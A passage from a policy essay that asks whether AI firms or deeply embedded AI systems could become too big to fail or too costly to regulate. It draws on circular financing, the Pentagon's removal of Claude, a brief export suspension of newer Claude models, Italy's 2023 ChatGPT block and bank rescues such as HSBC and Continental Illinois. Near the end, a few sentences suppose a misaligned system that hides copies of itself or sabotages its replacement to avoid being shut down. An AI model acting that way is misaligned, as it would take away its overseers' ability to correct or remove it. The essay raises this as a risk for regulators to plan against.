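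Their weight in the stock market is far greater. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, made up 8 per cent of the S&P 500 index of large American companies in October 2026. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that AI-linked companies account for nearly half of the index. That half presumably includes companies that earn much of their money from other products.

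The companies are also closely connected because they finance one another. In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia, and Nvidia promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would cover a large part of the bill. OpenAI then committed to buying $300 billion of cloud computing from Oracle. According to Warren's letter, companies had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for OpenAI, while OpenAI itself showed comparatively little debt. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* reports that the International Monetary Fund counted fourteen circular deals in the industry since 2023. These deals involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, and depended on $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

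Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser who works for the investment firm PGIM, told Axios that if OpenAI stumbled, companies such as Microsoft and Meta would buy fewer chips because they would no longer fear falling behind. Perhaps half of the capital spending that was lifting American growth would stop. Lenders have accepted chips as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, and that collateral would lose value just as borrowers were struggling to repay. According to Stanciuc, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has warned that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis did.

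Complexity makes these risks hard to measure. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the European Central Bank (ECB) counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that large technology companies keep off their balance sheets. Only three months earlier, Stanciuc had cited nearly $2.4 trillion for Big Tech's AI spending commitments. The two counts may cover different companies and contracts, but the size of the gap is worrying. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing hides the level of real demand. If a chipmaker lends a customer the money to buy its chips, the sale may reflect the customer's need for chips less than the chipmaker's willingness to lend.

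The debts have spread across borders too. According to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish news report, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres account for nearly 8 per cent of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run. Many of their debts will outlast the chips they paid for. But according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB considers euro-area banks "well positioned" to absorb a shock and sees more weakness among investment funds and other non-banks. This is an important difference from 2008, when the banks themselves were failing.

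So the industry resembles a systemically important bank in its size, connections, complexity and foreign debts. The remaining indicator, substitutability, varies widely between companies. Someone who drafts letters with ChatGPT can switch to a competitor's model the same day. Nvidia's customers would find it much harder to buy equally good chips elsewhere, although the chips they already own would keep working if Nvidia closed.

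### Why one developer's failure might do little damage

The economist Gary Smith argues that OpenAI's failure would not bankrupt any of its creditors, and that rivals could take over its users. Altman made a similar argument when he retracted the backstop remark, writing that if OpenAI failed, other companies would keep serving customers and the economy would be fine.

The argument about users is convincing for most users if rivals have enough computing capacity. Rivals could probably buy or rent OpenAI's, since its data centres would still exist after a bankruptcy. The argument about creditors is less certain. CoreWeave, a cloud company that runs data centres for OpenAI, took on much of its debt to fulfil its OpenAI contract. Losing OpenAI as a customer could bankrupt CoreWeave even if OpenAI owed it nothing when it failed. The harm to the economy would then depend on how much CoreWeave's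 lenders could afford to lose.

AI companies also fail more slowly than banks. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, so a bank they distrust may collapse within days. A developer that can't repay a ten-year loan can keep its servers running while a court decides who will own them.

The price of insuring a company's debt against default gives a rough idea of whether lenders expect a rescue. If they were sure that the government would pay the company's debts, this insurance would cost almost nothing. For CoreWeave, which has about $50 billion of debt, the price rose to 1,314 basis points, according to Horowitz. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt costs about $1.3 million a year. Lenders evidently thought that CoreWeave might default and were not counting on a rescue.

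Singh accepted that an OpenAI failure could spread through the economy, but he did not consider the company too big to fail because he didn't think the government would step in. He separates the damage a failure would do from the government's willingness to prevent it, which the phrase "too big to fail" tends to combine. The Basel indicators measure only the damage. Events at Nvidia in November 2026 provided some evidence about the government's willingness to step in.

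### The rescue of Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could backstop the financing of the company's AI infrastructure. She later said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Altman put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, arguing that if one leading American developer failed, others would take its place. His argument may not hold if several developers failed together, since they depend on many of the same investors and suppliers.

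Nvidia's shares fell 13 per cent in the week of the resignation, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Shares Crash 13% In A Week, Wiping Out $573 Billion*, and another 23 per cent the week after. By 20 November, Nvidia had lost $1.5 trillion in market value, according to *Financial Times* figures that Common Dreams cites.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Doesn't answer the big questions* that the S&P 500 had lost about $8 trillion since its record on 6 October. Huang's departure explains only part of that loss. The market had been falling for a month before the scandal because investors doubted that the spending on AI would pay off.

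On 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, days after announcing that it did not intend to. According to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, President Donald Trump said that his administration had assured Nvidia there were no national security concerns about Huang's return, and that the market's decline had "probably" affected his thinking. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Trump told CNBC he had called into the board meeting, while the Associated Press says he declined to say whether he had. An unnamed source in *Too big to fail* described Huang himself as "too big to fail".

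The shares rose more than 31 per cent that day but remained about 31 per cent below their October peak. The S&P 500 recovered about $3 trillion of the $8 trillion it had lost.

Many commentators called this a bailout. It was an unusual one, because the government spent no public money and Nvidia was in no danger of bankruptcy. The company had just reported quarterly revenue above $100 billion for the first time. It was closer to being too big to punish, except that Nvidia's own board imposed the punishment. Whether the authorities also went easier on the company is more relevant to regulation.

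The evidence so far is mixed. On the day of the reinstatement, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist that makes it hard for American companies to sell to it. The following week, House investigators questioned Huang for more than 11 hours, and he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary in case he refused to appear (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

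Trump, however, urged Congress to end its investigation into Nvidia's compliance with export rules if it found nothing. He wrote that he did not want to preside over a "Financial Collapse", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Nvidia investigation should end if ‘nothing is found’*. His appeal supports the premise that governments hold back when acting could cause serious economic harm, though he could not decide for Congress.

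### What a financial rescue means for regulation

A government that rescues a company gains power over it. The Korea Times opinion column *Chips too big to fail* (2026) argues that the Trump administration used the market panic to impose its will on Nvidia with no apparent downside. Trump later raised the possibility of the government buying a stake in the company, according to Horowitz.

But a government with power over a company may still be reluctant to regulate it. A president who stepped in partly to stop a fall in the market has a reason not to use his influence in ways that would cause another. A government stake would create a similar conflict, because restricting the company's products would lose the government money on its own investment.

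The rescue may also encourage others to become harder to replace. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s bail-out will not be the AI boom’s last*, another opinion column, suggests that a technology boss who might need saving should make himself indispensable, for example by discouraging succession planning. A developer that expected officials to spare an irreplaceable AI model would likewise have less reason to help customers keep alternatives.

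None of this makes a model technically harder to switch off. Suppose the total value of a developer's shares falls by 80 per cent in a month, from $500 billion to $100 billion. The hospitals that use its model still have the same staff and backup systems, and replacing the model would take as long as before. The crash may even make restriction easier, because a ban could now cost shareholders at most $100 billion instead of $500 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher interviewed in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), sees a crash as an opportunity for reform and urges lawmakers to prepare for it. The opportunity might come only after prices stop falling, because officials would be afraid of making a panic worse.

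Fixed debts are a more serious obstacle. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that this gives the company a powerful incentive to oppose any pause. If the payments were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe about $41 billion a year regardless of its sales. If a government suspended the company's leading model for six months, Anthropic would lose much of its revenue while still owing about $21 billion for that period. A suspension meant as a temporary precaution could therefore bankrupt the company unless its lenders agreed to wait.

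The prospect of bankruptcy should not stop a government from regulating an AI company if it is willing to let the company fail and knows that someone else could run the service. This is one reason why opposing bailouts is consistent with supporting regulation. Schiff has done both. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he asked in October for federal monitoring of frontier models. If Congress were prepared to let AI companies go bankrupt, a developer could not avoid a safety order by warning that it would go under.

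Fear of falling share prices could still weaken measures much milder than a ban. Users lose little when inspectors visit a laboratory, but investors might sell their shares if they expected tighter rules to follow. Officials who watched share prices closely might then avoid even precautions that would barely affect users. Nvidia's shares soared on 23 November, the same day that the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, which gives little support to this concern. But Huang's return would probably have outweighed any bad news that day, and losing access to one customer matters much less to Nvidia than a limit on what its largest customers may build.

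## What happened when governments cut off AI systems already in use

Cases in which governments cut off AI systems already in use test two premises of the too-big-to-fail claim: that restricting a system does more harm as more people adopt it, and that the prospect of great harm makes governments hold back. These cases are easier to judge than those in which a government may have held back for fear of a market crash, because it is hard to tell from outside whether that fear was the reason. The Pentagon took about seven months in 2026 to remove Anthropic's Claude, during military operations against Iran. The US Commerce Department's order against two newer Claude models lasted eighteen days, and Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 lasted four weeks.

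### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret projects. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

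Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and it soon became part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models to identify possible targets. Officials also used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

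In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Rita Lin, the judge who later reviewed the dispute, saw the two threats as contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

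### The order and the six-month deadline

On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and wrote, "We don't need it". But he gave the military six months to phase it out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

Officials soon acknowledged how much the military relied on Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in Iran operations (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

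A Pentagon memo of 6 March allowed exemptions beyond the deadline for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", as Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) reports. Under the same memo, officials had to prioritise removing Anthropic's products from systems that support nuclear weapons and missile defence. These instructions could easily conflict. The risk of a catastrophic fault in a missile defence system is a reason to remove a suspect model first, but a badly managed removal could be dangerous too.

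Other users could leave much more easily. Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor, expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Within days of the ban, an investor told CNBC that ten defence companies in his firm's portfolio had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

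The difference between Lockheed Martin and Maven supports the premise that restricting an AI system is more disruptive when its users depend on it. Both faced an order against the same company in the same month, but Lockheed Martin had kept its suppliers interchangeable, while Palantir had built parts of Maven around Claude. Lockheed Martin's forecast of "minimal" disruption may be optimistic, since a company has an obvious reason to tell investors and customers that it will cope. Still, there is a large gap between a company that expected little disruption and an official who needed a month just to begin.

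### Resistance and estimates of the cost

Military staff were among those who resisted. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Pentagon staff who put off replacing Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay the phase-out, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

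Farhi and Tirole's work on bank rescues suggests that users would behave this way if they doubted that a government would carry out its threat.

Users who did comply had to find other ways to do their work. One official told Reuters that staff were now doing some tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel, such as searching large data sets. Developers stood to lose the agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) they had built to sift data. Palantir would have to replace Claude in Maven and rebuild parts of the software. Its Maven-related contracts could bring in more than $1 billion, but the cost of replacing Claude may have been far smaller.

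Joe Saunders, the head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that security certification for a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months. Saunders knew the process because he had helped the military adopt AI chatbots, but this was also the kind of work that the order disrupted.

The Pentagon finished sooner than one would expect from his estimate, partly because OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI already had defence contracts when Trump gave his order. The Pentagon had approved xAI for classified work that same week, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). If Anthropic had still been the only company approved for such work, the military would have had to keep Claude or do without such a model on its classified networks.

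### When the Pentagon stopped

Claude was still in use when the six months ended in late August. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Trump's order and more than five weeks after the deadline.

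The BBC's sources gave a different account of Maven. Several said Claude was embedded in it, and people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon had been using Claude as recently as the previous week, including in operations against Iran. Michael had a reason to make the change sound quick and easy, but some of the BBC's sources were contractors or former officials whose knowledge may have been out of date. Palantir may also have moved its main workflows off Claude while some units kept using it. The Pentagon's statement is the only evidence that use had ended completely, and the department could have made it in good faith if it did not know its staff were still using Claude.

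Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may have been right, because the models changed a great deal in the six months between their statements. If rival models did catch up, waiting made Claude easier to remove, whereas the too-big-to-fail claim predicts that removal gets harder with time.

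An official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence about the effect of losing Claude, because the official blamed the Pentagon's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Those limits would have slowed any model.

Nobody has published a total cost for the removal. Anthropic's lawyers estimated that the government's actions put hundreds of millions to several billion dollars of the company's 2026 revenue at risk, according to Mint's *‘Extraordinary circumstances’*. But much of what Anthropic might lose would go to its competitors. The military lost staff time, had to rebuild software and perhaps had worse intelligence during a war. Any loss of intelligence would be very hard to measure, even with full access to the records.

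High costs therefore delayed the removal but did not stop it. Officials allowed a long transition, offered exemptions and missed their deadline, but they went ahead even while using the system in combat operations. This is evidence against the strongest version of the premise that governments hold back from cutting off AI systems already in use, at least when they can buy a similar product elsewhere.

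### Replacing a system and shutting it down

Phasing out an AI system causes much smaller losses than cutting it off suddenly, but the system keeps running in the meantime. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency loses 10 for every month without the system and needs seven months to replace it. The agency would lose 70 by stopping immediately, but would avoid that loss by keeping the system until the replacement is ready.

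But suppose the system also has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a disaster that would cost 5,000. Over seven months, the expected harm is about 340, nearly five times the cost of stopping immediately. A long phase-out makes sense only if the system is not very dangerous.

The government's conduct suggests that it did not think Claude was very dangerous. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the ban, and that the government was still discussing work with the company on a newer model, Mythos. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The case is good evidence that a government can replace an AI supplier, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a dangerous system in an emergency.

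According to the court's order, Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running inside a national security system, and could not see directly how the military used it. This protects the military from interference by its supplier, but it would also complicate an emergency shutdown. A regulator who told Anthropic to stop a dangerous model could not rely on Anthropic to stop the copies in national security systems. The regulator would need the cooperation of the military, which might be the user least willing to give it.

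### What the courts allowed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so two courts reviewed his decisions. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war. The court might have weighed these differently for a company whose losses would spread through the economy.

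On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. She struck down the designation before her and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic. The government's only official justification was a four-page memo, which it wrote after taking two of the three actions the memo was supposed to justify.

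On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts, but the California ruling against the broader restrictions still stands, according to MeriTalk.

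Other agencies could therefore keep buying Claude. In September, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, still listed it at $1 per user, and it extended the offer to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). The government-wide ban failed in court because it was unlawful, which had little to do with Claude's price or anyone's dependence on it.

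The litigation continues. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

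The Pentagon case is an easier test than regulation would be, because a customer can stop buying a product for almost any reason. A regulator who bans the product for everyone has to show legal authority and evidence, and a court may reject the ban for too little evidence even when the danger is real. These legal limits could protect a superintelligence even while its users could still give it up.

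### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While the Pentagon was still removing Claude, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order came on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch. Export controls restrict the supply of goods and technology to foreigners, but Anthropic responded to the order by disabling both models worldwide, including for American customers.

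The government eased the order for about 100 organisations on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June. The models had been unavailable to most customers for eighteen days.

A single government order thus cut off users worldwide from two frontier models. Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to the models, but it could not have recalled a model that users had downloaded. Users outside the United States lost access because of a decision by a government they had not elected, so a country that relies on foreign AI may be harmed by an intervention it has no say in.

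The order came too early to test whether dependence makes intervention more disruptive, because customers had not had time to rebuild their work around the new models. They could presumably return to the older models they had been using the week before, or switch to a competitor's. They mostly lost the improvement they had expected from the new models.

The reversal is harder to interpret because the dates alone fit two explanations. Officials may have lifted the order because they no longer thought the models were dangerous enough to restrict, which would mean regulation worked as intended. Or they may have given in because customers, the company or others in government wanted the models back. That would support the premise that governments hold back when restriction is disruptive, and it would be worrying so soon after a launch, when the disruption should be close to its lowest.

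The exemption for about 100 organisations is ambiguous in the same way. If officials granted it because these organisations depended on the models too heavily to lose them, it shows a limit to what the government was willing to do. But officials may instead have trusted the organisations to use the models safely, and then the exemption was a sensible way to reduce disruption while keeping most of the order's protection.

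### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI on 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. It also cited a recent data leak. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

The authority then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after giving users more information about how it used their data, offering them a way to object to having their data used in training, and adding an age check. The temporary block was effective regulation because it made the company change its conduct.

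The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to study what programmers lose when they suddenly can't use ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in output in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days. For example, if output fell from 10 to 6 in Italy and from 10 to 9 in the other countries, they would attribute a loss of 3 to the block.

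One study of Italy's block on ChatGPT found that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made much more use of tools for getting around internet restrictions, which can make a user appear to be in a country where ChatGPT was still available. The recovery may therefore show that programmers could manage without ChatGPT, or that they had found a way back to it.

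The 50 per cent figure seems to overstate ChatGPT's value to programmers. If half of the programmers had been using it, those users' output would have had to fall to zero to halve the average. Some programmers may have spent those two days looking for a way around the block, and output on GitHub varies a lot from day to day.

A later version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample of more than 36,000 users, and it is no longer clear that the block reduced output overall. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the block, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks.

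Italy's experience is consistent with the premise that restricting a system causes little disruption before people have rebuilt their work around it. Few organisations could have done that in the four months before the block. But the disruption was also limited because people could easily get around the block, and a government could not count on that if it shut a system down everywhere.

### Comparing the cases

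| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | About two years | Three days | Four months |
| How embedded | Deeply, in intelligence and targeting work | Hardly at all | Lightly |
| Substitutes | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Older Claude models and competitors' models | Other software, or ChatGPT through a foreign connection |
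| Cost to users | Rebuilt software, slower work, unknown effect on operations | Up to eighteen days without the new models | A brief disruption of uncertain size |
| How it ended | Pentagon said use had ceased after 220 days, lawsuit continues | Government lifted the order | OpenAI made changes and restored the service |

The most embedded system took by far the longest to remove, as expected if removal gets harder with adoption. But three cases are too few to show how quickly the difficulty rises, and these three also differ in other ways. For instance, the Pentagon has to certify software for classified networks, which would slow the replacement of even a lightly used program.

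In all three cases the government cut off an AI system, and most of its users had an alternative. A government that wants to keep the ability to do this has an interest in maintaining several suppliers. Michael drew the same lesson, telling reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic.

### Why a superintelligence would be a harder case

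None of these systems was a superintelligence, and people still knew how to do much of the work without them. An analyst who loses Claude can still search the data in Excel, but more slowly. If a superintelligence were designing medicines or defending networks in ways that no human understood, people might have no slower method to return to.

None of the systems tried to prevent its own removal. Anthropic fought the designation in court, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to. The Pentagon still needed seven months. A company that refused to help, or a misaligned system that hid copies of itself or sabotaged its replacement, could make the process much longer.

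The governments' motives also differed from the one that matters most for the claim, which is worry that a popular and obedient system might be misaligned. Italy was enforcing privacy law. The Pentagon removed Claude because Anthropic insisted on restrictions, and replaced it with models whose suppliers had agreed to any lawful use. Hegseth and Trump saw a challenge to their authority and were willing to give up a good deal to defeat it. Officials worried about misalignment in an obedient system would not face such a challenge.

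However, the Pentagon case shows that officials do not always wait for strong evidence. They relied on a four-page memo when they began removing a system the military was using in a war. If political leaders came to fear a superintelligence as much as these leaders resented Anthropic, they might act on early warning signs despite the disruption. Their order would still have to hold up in court, where too little documented evidence could again be a problem.

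The Pentagon could also move its work to OpenAI, Google and xAI because it had no objection to their models. If all four companies' models had shared a dangerous tendency, switching suppliers would not have removed it. No government has yet tried to withdraw a whole class of AI systems at once. Developers have voluntarily paused training, but models already in use keep running during such a pause.

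## What banks and other powerful companies show about escaping the law

Governments have been trying to restrain powerful banks and trading companies for centuries, but AI companies for only a few years. The longer record is a better test of the third premise, that high costs make governments hold back from effective regulation. The forum commenter who made the too-big-to-fail claim relied on only one example from that record, the bank HSBC.

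### What HSBC did and what it paid

In December 2012, HSBC admitted breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions. According to the Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank's American subsidiary. The subsidiary had put Mexico in its lowest risk category and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. Other parts of the group had handled about $660 million in forbidden payments for customers in Iran, Cuba, Sudan, Libya and Burma. Staff removed the countries' names from payment messages so that American banks' filters would not catch the payments.

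HSBC paid about $1.92 billion, made up of a $1.256 billion forfeiture and $665 million in civil penalties. One analyst calculated that this equaled about five weeks of the bank's income. HSBC also signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets certain conditions. Prosecutors did not charge any HSBC employees.

The government was unwilling to convict HSBC, but it spent five years telling the bank how to run part of its business. Besides paying a penalty, which alone it could have treated as a cost of doing business, HSBC replaced almost all of its senior managers, took back bonuses from some of its compliance officers and accepted an outside monitor for five years, as the Justice Department announced at the time. Prosecutors could revive the case if HSBC broke the agreement, until they let the charges lapse in December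 2017. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the bank's conduct had improved by then, because the monitor's reports stayed confidential.

### Why prosecutors held back

In March 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because criminal charges might damage the national or even the world economy. Two months later he said people had misconstrued his remark and that banks were "not too big to jail". According to The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016), he was still saying in 2016 that prosecutors had lacked the evidence to charge big banks.

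The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) gives a different account of the HSBC decision. It warrants some caution because the committee's Republican staff wrote it while a Democrat was president, the committee never formally adopted it, and the Justice Department refused to hand over its records. The staff relied on internal emails from the Treasury, which had taken part in the negotiations.

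The emails show that the Justice Department's money laundering section wanted HSBC to plead guilty. On 4 September 2012, the section's chief told the other agencies that the department was considering this. On 10 September, George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could spread panic through the financial system. The next day, the regulator that had licensed HSBC to operate as a bank in the United States said that a conviction would force it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the licence. British supervisors called HSBC the "second most systemically important bank in the world" and said that even a threat to the licence could cause a global financial disaster.

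The prosecutors then stopped joining the agencies' weekly calls. On 7 November, at a meeting Holder attended, the department offered HSBC's executives a deferred prosecution agreement. The offer was take-it-or-leave-it, with a week to accept, but HSBC kept negotiating for almost a month and won some changes. For example, under the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would lose the whole year's bonus. Under the final version, only senior executives could lose it, and the loss was no longer automatic.

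The sequence of events is good evidence that fear for the financial system influenced the decision, but it can't show that this fear was decisive, because nobody outside the Justice Department has seen its deliberations. The changes to the agreement are a small sign that HSBC's importance weakened the milder measures as well as ruling out the harshest one. But companies of all sizes negotiate their settlements, so HSBC might have won the same changes if it had been a tenth as large.

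There was little basis for the fear that prosecuting HSBC would damage the financial system. A Treasury official testified that the Justice Department had asked what the effect would be, and that the Treasury had been unable to offer "any meaningful assessment". The disaster that British supervisors described would have come from HSBC losing its charter, which a conviction would not have revoked automatically. Charging individual bankers would not have threatened the charter at all, so the bank's size doesn't explain why nobody went to prison. Holder's explanation, a lack of evidence, may be right about individuals even if it is unconvincing about a bank that admitted the facts.

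Later cases suggest that prosecutors could have gone further. In 2014, Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in the United States to helping clients evade taxes, and the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating sanctions, an offence similar to HSBC's. Regulators let both banks keep their American licences, and neither plea set off a panic. In HSBC's case, British supervisors had asked for careful planning and for every agency to have contingency plans ready, but they had not opposed a guilty plea outright. With that kind of preparation, convicting a large bank turned out to be manageable, so part of the danger of convicting HSBC in 2012 probably came from a lack of preparation.

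### How "too big to fail" got its name

The phrase "too big to fail" became popular because of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that, unlike HSBC, came close to collapse. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* describes how the bank grew quickly in the late 1970s by lending to oil and gas companies, borrowing much of the money from large investors who could withdraw it at short notice. An employee warned in an internal memo that bad loans might be going unnoticed, but her superiors largely ignored her.

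In May 1984, rumours of trouble started a run, and Continental lost about 30 per cent of its funding in ten days. At least 180 other banks had substantial amounts at risk in Continental. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which normally protects only deposits up to a limit, guaranteed all of Continental's creditors and lent it $2 billion. When the run resumed that summer, the FDIC took an 80 per cent stake in the parent company. The shareholders lost their investment and the managers lost their jobs. The FDIC put its own loss at $1.1 billion.

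At a congressional hearing that autumn, the official who supervised national banks admitted that the government had no way to manage the failure of the largest ones. "We have a new kind of bank," Congressman Stewart McKinney replied. "It is called too big to fail." The Cleveland Fed's *Origins of Too Big to Fail* lists three earlier bank rescues that officials undertook for similar reasons between 1972 and 1980, and a near-rescue in 1983.

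Continental is poor evidence that size protects a company from regulators. Its owners and managers lost everything they had in the bank, and a government agency became its majority owner. The lenders who had made the bank's growth possible lost nothing, so the moral hazard was mostly theirs. The rescue also may not have been necessary. Researchers who studied other banks' share prices found mixed but generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread.

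In 2008, governments extended the same protection to other kinds of company. The Federal Reserve helped to finance the sale of Bear Stearns, an investment bank, and lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG in return for a stake of nearly 80 per cent. *Origins of Too Big to Fail Policy* notes that people often cite Continental as the precedent for these rescues and the rescue of Citibank. The government did not rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy the day before the loan to AIG. The panic that followed showed how much damage a failure could do, and it probably made officials more reluctant to risk another.

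Congress had tried to prevent this after Continental by passing a law in 1991 that required several senior officials to approve any rescue of uninsured creditors. Wall (2016) recounts that the problem persisted through the financial crisis, that Congress tried again in 2010, and that many people still doubted it had succeeded.

### The rules that came with importance

After 2008, governments wrote additional rules for the largest banks, and the more important a bank was, the stricter its rules became. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) examines the results. The board is an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, so it was judging reforms its own members had designed.

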